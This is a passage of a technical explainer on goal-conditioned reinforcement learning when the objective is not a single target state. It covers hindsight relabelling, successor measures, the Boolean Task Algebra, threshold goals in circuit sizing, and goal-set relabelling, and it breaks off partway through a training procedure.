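# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning when the objective is not a target state

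## Goals, rewards and objectives that name no target state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a high total numerical reward. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning (GCRL), a single agent learns many tasks at once, and each task is to reach a goal that the agent receives as an extra input. The goal is most commonly a state, meaning a complete description of how the world should look. Researchers apply GCRL mostly to simulated robots that walk through mazes or move objects. Its main attraction is that nobody has to design a reward for each task, because it is enough to check whether the world matches the description.

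Many reasonable instructions do not specify a target state. "Put the cube somewhere in the tray" allows very many final states, "keep pushing it left" has no final state, and "slide it as far as you can" has one that nobody knows beforehand.

### A robot pushing a cube

For a robot arm at a table with a cube on it, the state lists everything relevant at one moment: the angles and velocities of the joints, and the position, rotation and velocity of the cube. An action is something the robot can do in one time step. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used a simulated arm for which each action was four numbers, three for where the gripper should move and one for the gap between its two fingers. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action based on the state, possibly with some randomness. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities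 that depend only on the current state and action (the "Markov" property).

The reward is a number attached to each step, for instance 1 when the cube sits on a mark and 0 otherwise. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the value in those robot experiments, a reward of 1 counts for 0.82 after ten steps and 0.36 after fifty. The return is the discounted sum, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, and the value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, a discount and a distribution of starting states make up a Markov decision process. Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected return. An objective that is an expected sum of per-step rewards is called additive.

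### Giving the policy a goal

A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ picks its action from the state and a goal $g$ together. The survey by Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, adds three things to the Markov decision process: a set of goals, a distribution from which goals are drawn at random, and a mapping $\phi$ from each state to the goal it achieves. If goals are full states, $\phi$ changes nothing. The usual reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and the agent maximises its expected return averaged over goals:

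$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot \mid \cdot,\, g)}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = g)\Big].$$

In a continuous world, a robot practically never reaches a given state exactly. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, therefore call a reward given only at the exact goal state "infinitely sparse". They point out that even in discrete worlds this reward becomes exponentially sparser as the state gains components. Practitioners therefore reward any state within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the goal, or replace the indicator reward (nonzero only at the goal) with a probability density.

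A common variant gives a reward of −1 for every step until arrival. ICLR Blogposts' *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* links the two versions to different behaviour. With a reward of 1 at the goal, the best policy reaches it and stays as long as possible, while in the variant, known as the stochastic shortest path problem, the best policy gets there fastest. The behaviours differ because the shortest-path version ends the episode on arrival, not because its reward is negative. If the episode continued, a reward of −1 away from the goal and 0 at it would be the original reward minus one, so every policy's return would fall by the same constant and their ranking would not change.

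Suppose the goal fixes only the cube's position. A hard shove sends the cube over the mark at step 10 and off the table. A gentle push brings it to rest on the mark at step 20. If the episode ends on arrival, the shove is better. If the episode never ends, the shove earns a single reward worth 0.82, and the gentle push earns about 33 in total. When nothing is random and the robot can stop at the goal, arriving early is best under both objectives, which may be why papers switch between them so easily. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as reaching any state in the fewest steps, writes the objective as the discounted sum of rewards at the goal, and ends each evaluation episode on arrival.

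### Hindsight relabelling

With a reward this sparse, an untrained robot moves randomly, the cube never lands on the mark, and every reward is 0, so the robot has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this with hindsight relabelling, which reuses a recorded trajectory by treating a state it reached as though it had been the goal. Their example is a hockey shot that misses the net to the right but would have scored if the net had been further right. For the cube, the procedure works as follows.

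1. Choose a goal, say the cube at mark A, and run the current policy for one episode. Suppose the cube ends up at B.
2. Store each transition (state, action, next state) with goal A and its reward. Every step counts as a failure.
3. Pick one or more states that the episode reached after that transition, such as the final one, with the cube at B.
4. Recompute the reward as though B had been the goal, and store this second copy as well. In the copy, the episode succeeds.
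5. Train on random batches that mix both kinds of copy, then start again from step 1.

Relabelling is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the robot takes but not how the cube responds. A transition recorded on the way to A is therefore equally valid data for learning to reach B. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. As *GCHR* (2025) notes, relabelling gives even failed trajectories a positive reward by construction. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) classes relabelling as self-supervision, since the agent's own experience supplies the training signal without an external reward.

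Relabelling had a large effect in the original experiments. On a toy task of flipping $n$ bits to match a target string, a standard deep Q-learning agent succeeded with up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. On three simulated arm tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and placing it), the baseline algorithm solved none without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it, although half of the pick-and-place episodes started with the box already in the gripper. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried hand-shaped rewards based on the distance between object and target, which failed on every task with or without relabelling. One explanation they offer is that such a reward penalises clumsy early contact, and in some runs the robot learned not to touch the box.

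Blier and colleagues find it unclear how much of the sparsity problem relabelling solves in continuous spaces. Relabelling also requires that, for any state the robot reaches, one can name a goal which that state satisfies. This is trivial when goals are states, since each state satisfies itself, but the requirement matters a good deal for objectives without a target state.

### The successor measure

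Fix a policy and count how much time it spends in each state, with step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. The result is the successor measure. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, define it for any set $X$ of states:

$$M^\pi(s, a, X) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1}\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(s_k \in X \text{ after starting in } s \text{ with action } a\big).$$

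Their count begins at the next state; other work begins at the current one. Either way the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns the measure into a probability distribution $p^\pi_\gamma$, the share of discounted time spent in each state. If the return carries the same factor, and the reward depends only on the state, then

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi_\gamma}\big[r(s)\big].$$

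A policy's return is the average reward under its successor measure. This holds because the return adds up rewards step by step, and the average groups the same terms by state.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy has the cube at A on step 0, B on step 1, and C from step 2 onwards. The discounted shares of time at A, B and C are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81. A reward of 1 at C alone gives a return of 0.81. Adding a reward of 2 at B raises the return to 0.99, which can be calculated without running the policy again. Blier and colleagues write this relation as $V = MR$, where the matrix $M$ depends only on the policy and the environment, and the vector $R$ contains only the rewards.

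For a reward of 1 at $g$ and 0 elsewhere, the average on the right is $p^\pi_\gamma(g)$. So GCRL trains a policy that, when commanded to reach $g$, spends as large a share of its time there as it can. The identity evaluates any reward for one fixed policy, whereas a goal-conditioned value function switches policy with every goal. The values of "cube at the left end" and "cube at the right end" belong to two different policies, one that goes left and one that goes right, so their sum is generally not the value of any policy. Blier and colleagues conclude that goal-conditioned values hold no information on how to optimise a reward spread over many states. For the same reason, Touati and colleagues distinguish goal-state methods from zero-shot methods, which take the reward function itself as the instruction and perform a task revealed only after training, with no further learning or planning.

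### Four kinds of objective without a target state

A region, or goal set, is a set of states any one of which counts as success, as in "put the cube in the tray." The reward is 1 anywhere in the set, and the return is the successor measure of the whole set. If a single target state replaces the tray, the policy must put the cube in a particular spot. It gets no reward for placing the cube elsewhere in the tray and can't choose whichever spot is easiest to reach. A policy that drops the cube at a different place in the tray every time would therefore score poorly on any single target state, even though it always achieves the original goal.

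A partially specified goal, such as placing a cube at a given point on a table regardless of where the arm ends up, fixes some state variables and leaves the others free. The states that satisfy it form a slice through the state space. A full target state fixes the other variables too. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026), whose method trains directly on goal sets, lists what a full state specifies in a cube task besides the cube's position: the robot's configuration, the gripper's state, velocities and other variables that aren't part of the goal. The robot then has to reach a particular pose as well as place the cube. This extra detail is useful if the pose matters because the next job starts from it. Otherwise it makes the task harder for no benefit.

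A directional objective asks the agent to keep changing the state in a certain way, such as "keep pushing the cube to the left". No state counts as arrival, so the natural reward is for transitions, such as the number of centimetres the cube moves left in a step. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) describes a general version from a method called Hilbert representations. The method learns a map $\phi$ that places states in a vector space where distance reflects travel time. It gives a reward of $(\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z$ for a step from $s$ to $s'$, where $z$ is the desired direction. Using a target state instead would require choosing an endpoint that the instruction doesn't specify. The motion stops early if the endpoint is close, and a distant endpoint may lie off the table. In either case, the usual 0-or-1 reward gives no credit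 for progress along the way.

An extremal objective asks for a quantity to be as large or as small as possible when the attainable value is not known beforehand. In the slippery-table task from the relabelling experiments, for example, the robot could be asked to strike the puck so that it slides as far as possible. Setting a target state would require knowing that distance in advance. If the robot could manage 80 centimetres, a target at 50 would reward a slide 30 centimetres short of its best. A target at 120 would be worse, because no policy could ever earn the reward, so all returns would be zero and a good strike would score no better than a bad one. Relabelling does not solve the problem. A recorded slide of 60 centimetres shows that 60 is possible but not whether a longer slide is, so success cannot be confirmed from any recorded state.

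The same robot can be given different kinds of objective, depending on the instruction. In the benchmark by Bortkiewicz and colleagues, the two-legged "cheetah", a widely used simulated runner, must reach one of two places, one on each side of its start. Liu and colleagues list a task with a partially specified goal, in which the cheetah must hold a specified speed. Asking it to run as fast as possible would set an extremal objective.

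### What counts as a goal

How much of this is a limitation of GCRL depends on what "goal" means. Park and colleagues use a narrow definition, in which "a goal is simply a full state". They chose this definition because it makes training fully unsupervised. Any recorded state can serve as a goal, and nobody needs to know which variables matter.

The broad usage is just as well established. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, defines a goal as a pair $(z_g, R_g)$. Here $z_g$ is an embedding, a compact code that the policy receives as input, and $R_g$ is a goal-achievement function that measures progress. The survey's examples range from a single target image to "find a red object or a wooden one". Even the paper that introduced hindsight relabelling, by Andrychowicz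 and colleagues, defines a goal broadly, as a yes-or-no condition on states that can fix one coordinate and ignore another. The goals in all its robot tasks specify only the object's position. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and allows any reward function as a goal, a setting that others call multi-task reinforcement learning.

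On the broad definition, all four kinds of objective are goals. The distance the puck slides, for example, can serve as $R_g$. But someone has to supply the achievement function, and relabelling an episode means evaluating that function for the new goal, which Matthews and colleagues assume they can do for every goal in their set. Their main test environment is a survival game that generates a new world each episode. The agent never sees the same observation twice, so a target state would be meaningless there, and they wrote 512 conditions instead, such as holding a certain number of an item or standing next to a certain creature. The narrow usage avoids this work but can express fewer instructions.

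### Three test suites

Much of the experimental evidence comes from three collections of simulated tasks built for offline learning, in which the agent trains only on data recorded beforehand.

- **OGBench**, by Park and colleagues, has 8 types of environment and 85 datasets for walking, manipulation and drawing. The policy receives a full state as its goal, but each task has its own success test, and in the cube tasks that test looks only at the position of the cubes.
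- **ExORL**, which Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, released, consists of data that exploring agents collected without any task reward, to which the experimenter then adds the rewards of tasks such as walking, flipping, running backwards or reaching a corner of a maze.
- **AntMaze**, from Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, puts a four-legged robot in one of three maze layouts and pays a reward of 1 only on reaching the goal location; OGBench includes larger and harder versions.

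## Reaching any state in a region

Suppose an agent that has learned to reach any individual state is asked to put a cube anywhere in a tray. The obvious method needs no further training. At every step, the agent compares the goal-conditioned values of all states with the cube in the tray and heads for the one with the highest value, switching if another becomes easier to reach. If $V^*_g(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$ when the goal is $g$, the method treats $\max_{g \in G} V^*_g(s)$ as the value of the region $G$. This is exactly right under certain assumptions, but without them it can be badly wrong, usually because of randomness in the environment.

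### When the best single state is enough

If the world is deterministic, rewards along the way do not depend on the goal, and the episode ends when the agent enters the region, then the best policy for the region from a given start $s$ follows one path, which enters the region at a state $g^*$. That path also reaches $g^*$, so the region's value can't exceed $V^*_{g^*}(s)$. The region's value also can't be lower than the value of any single state in it, because reaching that state counts as reaching the region. The region's value therefore equals the highest single-state value, and the obvious method of pursuing the state with that value is optimal.

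The obvious method also assumes that the episode ends on arrival, which is easy to overlook. For example, a cube might rock deterministically back and forth between two cells of the tray, in a task that gives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is 10 when the goal is the tray, but only 5.26 when the goal is the first cell and 4.74 when it is the second. The method would value the rocking cube at 5.26 and favor any resting place with a higher estimated value.

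The maximum is harder to compute over a large region. Four rooms are easy to compare, but a tray contains infinitely many cube positions, so the agent has to sample some of them or search. If a neural network estimates the values, taking the maximum also favours states whose values the network overestimates.

### Where chance breaks the method

Suppose a robot has one shot at sliding a puck into a tray with two slots, $g_1$ and $g_2$. Either slot counts as success, and a puck that misses both falls off the table. The robot can aim at $g_1$ (A), at $g_2$ (B), or at the divider between them (C), which always sends the puck into one of the slots.

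| Action | Lands in $g_1$ | Lands in $g_2$ | Dead end | Enters the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

The best action for $g_1$ is A, and the best for $g_2$ is B. Both single-goal values are 0.6, so the obvious method picks A or B and succeeds 60% of the time. C always succeeds, but it isn't the best action for either goal, so an agent that compares single-goal values never chooses it. More training would not help, because the values the agent uses are already correct.

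Adding each action's values across goals, instead of taking the maximum, works in this example, where C scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, but it can overrate other actions. Suppose an action D leads with probability 0.6 to a spot from which the robot can place the puck in either slot, and otherwise to a dead end. D is worth 0.6 for each slot, so its sum is 1.2 and it beats C, although its true chance of success is only 0.6. The sum counts reaching that spot twice, once for a robot that would go on to $g_1$ and once for one that would go on to $g_2$.

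The maximum is therefore too low in general and the sum too high, which gives a pair of bounds. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere,

$$\max_{g \in G} V^*_g(s) \;\le\; V^*_G(s) \;\le\; \sum_{g \in G} V^*_g(s).$$

The lower bound holds because a policy for any one state in the region is also a policy for the region. The upper bound holds because the return of the best policy for the region is the sum of its returns from each state, and each of these is at most the return of the best policy for that state alone. In the puck example, the bounds are 0.6 and 1.2, and the true value is 1.0.

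Both halves follow from more general results. In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) studied tasks whose reward is a function of the rewards of tasks already solved, with any transition probabilities. If the new reward is the maximum of the old ones, the new optimal value is at least the maximum of the old optimal values. If it is a weighted sum with positive weights, the new optimal value is at most the same weighted sum of the old ones. For a region made of separate states, the maximum of the states' rewards equals their sum, so both results apply. Adamczyk and colleagues also clipped value estimates to such bounds during learning and found that agents learned new tasks more efficiently.

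The inequality also limits how badly the obvious method can do. With $n$ states in the region, the largest single-goal value is at least $1/n$ of the sum of all $n$ values, so the method achieves at least $1/n$ of the best possible return. This guarantee is weak when $n$ is large. For example, suppose a tray is divided into 100 cells and two kinds of throw are available. One always lands in the tray, but in a random cell. The other is aimed at a chosen cell, which it hits 2% of the time, and otherwise misses the tray. The method chooses the aimed throw because the random one hits any given cell only 1% of the time. It therefore succeeds 2% of the time, although the random throw would always succeed.

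### The Boolean Task Algebra

In deterministic worlds, an agent can combine goals using "and" and "not" as well as "or". *Will it Blend?* (2018) showed how to combine value functions optimally, first for reinforcement learning with an entropy-based penalty added to the reward, then for the standard form. Its exact method covered only "or". *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) added "and" and "not", so that an agent trained on "collect blue objects" and "collect squares" could collect blue squares, or objects that are neither blue nor square, without further learning.

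Their setting has a fixed set of goal states, each of which ends the episode. All tasks share the same deterministic world and the same reward for every step before the end. They differ only in which goals give the high final reward and which give the low one. Each task is therefore defined by its set of high-reward goals, which is a region.

Ordinary value functions for two tasks may not contain enough information to solve their conjunction, such as collecting an object that is both blue and square. The value function for collecting blue objects measures how good the agent's position is relative to the nearest blue object, which may be a circle, and the one for collecting squares does the same for the nearest square, which may be beige. Neither needs to contain anything about a blue square farther away. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train an extended value function $\bar{Q}(s, g,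 a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent must end at goal $g$. The penalty for ending at any other goal is large enough that doing so is never worthwhile. The agent therefore learns how to reach every goal and what reward each one gives, including goals that are undesirable in the current task. Taking the maximum over $g$ recovers the ordinary value function.

The three rules work separately on each combination of state, goal and action:

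$$\bar{Q}_{1\ \text{or}\ 2} = \max(\bar{Q}_1, \bar{Q}_2), \qquad \bar{Q}_{1\ \text{and}\ 2} = \min(\bar{Q}_1, \bar{Q}_2), \qquad \bar{Q}_{\text{not}\ 1} = \bar{Q}_{\text{all}} + \bar{Q}_{\text{none}} - \bar{Q}_1.$$

Here $\bar{Q}_{\text{all}}$ belongs to the task that wants every goal (the "universal" task) and $\bar{Q}_{\text{none}}$ to the task that wants none (the "empty" task).

The rules are exact because the best route to a goal is the same whether or not the goal is a wanted one in the task. Each extended value is the sum of the step rewards along the route plus the final reward, and only the final reward varies between tasks. Suppose each step has a reward of −0.1, the final reward is 2 for a wanted goal and −0.1 for an unwanted one, and some goal is ten steps away. Its value is −1 + 2 = 1 if it is wanted and −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 if it isn't. If the goal is wanted in task 1 but not in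 task 2, "or" gives 1, "and" gives −1.1, and "not 1" gives 1 − 1.1 − 1 = −1.1. The agent would have learned the same values by training directly on the combined tasks.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the algebra in a grid of four rooms with a goal in the centre of each. The agent learned two tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms, and could then solve all 16 tasks that can be defined on the four goals. One of these was "neither top nor left", where the only goal is the bottom-right room, which neither training task had rewarded. With $K$ well-chosen base tasks, the agent can solve $2^{2^K}$ tasks. An extended value function takes more samples to learn than an ordinary one, by a roughly constant factor, so learning it is worthwhile only if the agent will face many tasks. The method also worked from images in a video game with six kinds of object.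 *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, a later journal article by Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, extended the theory from Boolean algebra to lattices, which are more general, and added a continuous-control task.

### Two value functions suffice

The original method learns about $\log_2 |G|$ base tasks as well as the universal and empty ones, where $|G|$ is now the number of goals in the whole set. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (June 2026) proved in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that the base tasks are redundant. Any task's extended value function is identical to the universal task's for wanted goals and to the empty task's for unwanted goals. To solve "blue and square", the agent first applies the logic to lists of goals to find those that are both blue and square. It then copies the values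 for those goals from the universal task's function and the rest from the empty task's.

This follows almost directly from the split into route cost and final reward, and Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof credit an earlier paper with noticing it. Wherever a goal is reachable, the two functions differ only by the gap between the high and low final rewards, which is 2.1 in the example above. One function and a constant therefore contain essentially all the information, and solving an "or" task reduces to the obvious method of choosing the best wanted goal.

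The empty task still has a role because the algebra maximises return, which does not always mean entering the region. With the rewards above, if the nearest wanted goal is more than 21 steps further away than an unwanted one, the best policy is to end the episode at the unwanted goal and avoid the extra step penalties. Someone who only wants the cube in the tray would have to set the final rewards further apart.

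Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared the two-function method with the original one in four environments:

- In grids with 4, 8 and 16 rooms' worth of goals, the original method needs four, five and six value functions. Both methods ended up with the same returns, but the two-function method got there sooner. Combining value functions also took less time, and the advantage grew with the number of goals.
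- In the video game, two networks replaced four. The original method needed fewer training steps per network but more in total, and the final returns were similar.
- In an office grid world and a simulated robot navigation task, the comparison used tasks written in temporal logic, which prescribes an order of events. Learning base tasks meant training 13 value functions in the office and six for the robot. It brought no improvement over two.

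In the last two environments, the existing method for temporal-logic tasks (Skill Machines) already trained only two functions, so the reduction in training was not new. The new method combined the functions faster. The robot result rests on two training runs, but the theory also predicts it, at least for deterministic environments.

### What happens under chance

Both the algebra and its two-function version take a maximum over goals at the end, so both have the failure shown in the puck example. The large penalty for ending at the wrong goal makes it worse. Action C lands in $g_2$ half the time, so even a penalty of −1 lowers its value for $g_1$ from 0.5 to 0, and the same happens for $g_2$. The penalty is harmless in a deterministic world, where an agent never ends at the wrong goal by accident, but when outcomes are random it leads the agent to avoid actions that are good for several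 goals at once.

In experiments the damage has been smaller than this suggests. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the agent slip in the four-room grid, sometimes moving in a random direction, and the combined policies stayed identical to the optimal ones or very close to them. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof raised the slip probability as high as 0.5 in the larger grids. Both methods stayed near the optimum at low slip probabilities and fell below it at high ones. The original method fell further, particularly on tasks whose logical expression contained many "nots". With 16 goals and about half the terms negated, it trailed the two-function method by 0.01 at a slip probability of 0.1 and by 0.85 at 0.5 (the reward for a wanted goal is 2). Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect that errors accumulate, because each "not" combines three imperfect estimates. In the video game the two methods did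 equally well at every slip probability, though both stayed below the optimum.

In these grid tests, the agent can recover from any slip in a few steps. A goal ends the episode only if the agent chooses to stay on it, and slips never affect that choice, so no agent ends at a goal by accident. The puck example is a harsher test because a miss is final. The obvious method's losses in practice probably depend more on how many mistakes are irreversible than on how much randomness there is.

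For the worst case, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof constructed a world in which every goal set needs its own policy. There is one starting state and one action for each non-empty set of goals. The action for a set of size $k$ lands on a random member of that set and costs $0.5/k^2$, so precise actions are expensive. With two goals, each paying 1, there are three actions:

| Action | Cost | Return if only $g_1$ is wanted | Return if either is wanted |
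|---|---|---|---|
| Go to $g_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to $g_2$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to either at random | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

The precise action is worth its larger penalty if only $g_1$ is wanted, but the random action is best if either goal will do. For any number of goals, an action that covers too few of the wanted ones incurs a larger penalty than necessary, and an action that covers too many risks reaching an unwanted one. With 10 goals, there are 1,023 possible nonempty goal sets, each with a different best action. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that taking a maximum or a weighted average over the value functions of a small set of policies cannot work in general, even if the number of policies grows polynomially with the number of goals.

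This conclusion concerns a rather artificial worst case. The world has as many actions as goal sets, so listing the actions alone takes exponential space. Each episode also ends after one action, so a table of each action's probability of reaching each goal would be enough to find the best action for any set. For each action, the agent would add the probabilities of the wanted goals and subtract the cost. This table is a small successor measure, and the obvious method ignores most of it because it evaluates each policy only on the goal it was trained for. In longer tasks, adding the probabilities is still valid, but the agent also needs a good policy to evaluate, and it may never have learned the best policy for the region.

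Earlier work does offer guarantees for stochastic worlds. *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* introduced bounds on how far a combined policy can fall short, and Nangue Tasse (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition*, a doctoral thesis, sets them out in full. Suppose the agent has learned its value functions to within an error $\varepsilon$ and can express the new task exactly in terms of old ones. In a deterministic world, the combined value function is then also accurate to within $\varepsilon$. In a stochastic world, the loss of the combined policy is at most

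$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\big(R_\Delta + \varepsilon\big),$$

where $R_\Delta$ is the gap between the high and low final rewards. The $R_\Delta$ term disappears only if the task has a single wanted goal.

That exception removes most of the guarantee's value for regions, which by definition contain more than one state. With final rewards of 0 and 1, no step costs and $\gamma = 0.98$, the bound allows a loss of 100, but the largest possible loss is 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Nangue Tasse does show that it is tighter than the corresponding bound for generalised policy improvement, a standard way of reusing old policies in which the agent takes, at each step, the action that looks best under any of them. For regions in stochastic worlds, the reassuring evidence therefore comes from the slip experiments, and the theory establishes little beyond the inequality above.

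The more direct remedy is to train on regions, as Vélez García and colleagues do for goals that fix only some variables. Training on regions is also practical for goals defined by a threshold.

### Thresholds as regions

"A gain of at least 50 decibels" describes the region of all states in which the gain is 50 decibels or more. Analog circuit design has many such requirements. The designer chooses transistor widths and capacitor sizes so that, for example, an amplifier amplifies enough, responds fast enough and does not use too much power. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PPAAS*, trained a goal-conditioned agent to choose these sizes. The state is the list of component sizes, an action changes them, and a circuit simulator measures the resulting performance. The goal is a list of specifications, such as a gain of at least 50 decibels, a bandwidth of at least 10 megahertz and a power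 of at most 10 milliwatts.

An episode succeeds when the circuit meets or beats every specification within 30 steps. The policy takes the specified thresholds as input, and the reward depends on whether the circuit satisfies them. The agent is therefore given no target component sizes, and it does not have to match the requested performance exactly or compare individual states in the region.

Manufacturing, supply voltage and temperature vary randomly, so the specifications have to hold under every simulated combination of these conditions, including the worst. Three of the four test circuits were simulated under 17 combinations in training and 45 in the final evaluation.

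Threshold regions are nested. An amplifier with a gain of 51 decibels meets every minimum-gain requirement of 51 decibels or less, so one success also achieves many easier goals. Kim and colleagues use this when choosing practice goals. They discard any candidate that an earlier success already beats on every specification, then favour the remaining candidates that are difficult according to the agent's value estimates. Hindsight relabelling also applies to threshold goals. The performance measured at a later step of the episode becomes the new list of thresholds, which the circuit that produced it meets by definition. Giving the relabelled copies somewhat lower rewards for partial success made results more consistent between training runs.

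The table gives success rates in percent on 500 requested specifications per circuit, averaged over ten training runs. The middle column shows the same kind of agent trained without selecting practice goals or relabelling. The last column shows RobustAnalog, an earlier method that trains for one fixed goal. Kim and colleagues set that goal to the strictest value of every specification, then checked which of the 500 requests its best design satisfied.

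| Circuit | Kim and colleagues | Without goal selection and relabelling | One strictest goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage amplifier | 92.6 | 77.6 | 0 |
| Cascode amplifier | 89.3 | 35.0 | 39.3 |
| Voltage regulator | 88.4 | 87.3 | 0 |
| Comparator | 69.6 | 69.0 | 78.3 |

The additions helped a lot on the two amplifiers but hardly at all on the other circuits. The last column shows the strategy that relies on nesting, which is to aim at the strictest combination of specifications. It was the best of the three strategies on the comparator, which has only two specifications, delay and power, but it satisfied no requests on the two-stage amplifier or the regulator. Those circuits have six or more competing specifications, and a design that fails to reach the strictest combination may also miss the easier requests, because its training did not reward the particular trade-off each request needs.

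Thresholds do not solve the problem of extremal objectives: an agent asked for 46 decibels stops there, even if 52 would cost nothing extra.

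## Goals that fix only some variables

In OGBench's single-cube task, a state is a list of 28 numbers, and only the three that give the cube's position count towards success. A full-state goal also fixes the other 25, including the cube's rotation, the arm's pose, and how fast each joint was turning when the goal was recorded.

These extra requirements interfere with training. Suppose the goal has the cube on a mark and the arm to its right. If an episode ends with the cube on that mark but the arm to its left, full-state training counts every step of the episode as a failure. To show the effect on value estimates, Vélez García and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps remain until the goal, then applied it along an episode in which the robot placed the cube successfully. With full-state goals, the prediction stayed close to its maximum throughout, which would give a policy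 no information about which actions help. With goals that contained only the cube's position, the prediction fell as the cube got closer.

### Choosing the variables before training

The usual remedy, which Andrychowicz and colleagues already used, is for the designer to choose the relevant variables in advance. The designer maps states to a smaller goal space and defines the reward by comparing states only in that space. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020) say in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations* that the designer has to provide such a mapping whenever only part of the state matters. Park and colleagues supply "oraclerep" variants of the OGBench tasks, whose goals contain only the relevant information, and *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports results on them.

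The drawback is that training fixes the definition of success. A policy trained on cube positions has no input for specifying a cube rotation or a gripper position, so each new definition needs a new model. In experiments by Vélez García and colleagues, one training run took about an hour and a half on a single graphics card, so training models for a handful of definitions would be practical. But 28 variables have about 268 million non-empty subsets, and the designer may not know beforehand which a user will want.

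Learning the goal representation from data doesn't solve this. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its distance, in time steps, from every other state. Two camera images that differ only in background noise are equally far from every other state, so they get the same description. The method uses a learned approximation of these distances, and it improved results across 20 OGBench tasks. But moving the arm to the left of the cube takes a different number of steps from moving it to the right, so the representation still distinguishes the two arm positions, and the goal is still a single target state.

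### Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling

In June 2026, Vélez García and colleagues published Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling, a method that gives the model the choice of goal variables as an input. It uses the fact that an agent that has reached a state has also reached every set of states containing it. If an episode ends with the cube at 5 and the arm at 7, the agent has reached the goal "cube at 5, arm at 7", but also "cube at 5" with the arm anywhere and "arm at 7" with the cube anywhere. Full-state relabelling trains the agent only on the first of these goals.

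The user defines a goal set with a reference state $g$ and a binary query $q$, which has a 1 for each variable that counts and a 0 for each that doesn't. The set contains every state that agrees with $g$ wherever $q$ is 1. To allow for small errors, the method measures a masked distance,

$$d_q(s, g) = \frac{1}{\lVert q \rVert_0} \sum_i q_i\,(s_i - g_i)^2,$$

where $\lVert q \rVert_0$ is the number of ones in the query. A state counts as a success if $d_q(s,g) \le \epsilon_q$, for some small tolerance $\epsilon_q$.

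Suppose the goal is (cube 5, arm 2) and the outcome is (cube 5, arm 7). If both variables count, the distance is $(0^2 + 5^2)/2 = 12.5$, a clear failure. If only the cube counts, it is $0^2/1 = 0$, a success. If only the arm counts, it is 25. Dividing by the number of variables that count gives an average, so an error in one variable weighs less when the query includes many others. A tolerance that suits three variables could be far too lenient for 28, so the method allows a different tolerance for each query.

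The network also has to know which variables count. Besides the ordinary state, it receives

$$\psi(s, g, q) = \big[\,q \odot s + (1-q) \odot e_s,\;\; q \odot g + (1-q) \odot e_g,\;\; q\,\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $e_s$ and $e_g$ are lists of placeholder values. For the cube-only query above, the masked goal is 5 followed by a placeholder, so the 2 that described the arm never reaches the network. The placeholders are learned along with everything else, which worked better than zeros or random values. The policy still receives the unmasked current state, because it needs to know where the arm is in order to move it.

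Training wraps around an existing goal-conditioned algorithm:

1. Draw a recorded transition from the dataset.
2. Choose a reference state. For value estimates, this is the current state 20% of the time, a later state from the same trajectory 50% of the time, and a random state from the dataset otherwise. For the policy, it is always a later state from the same trajectory.
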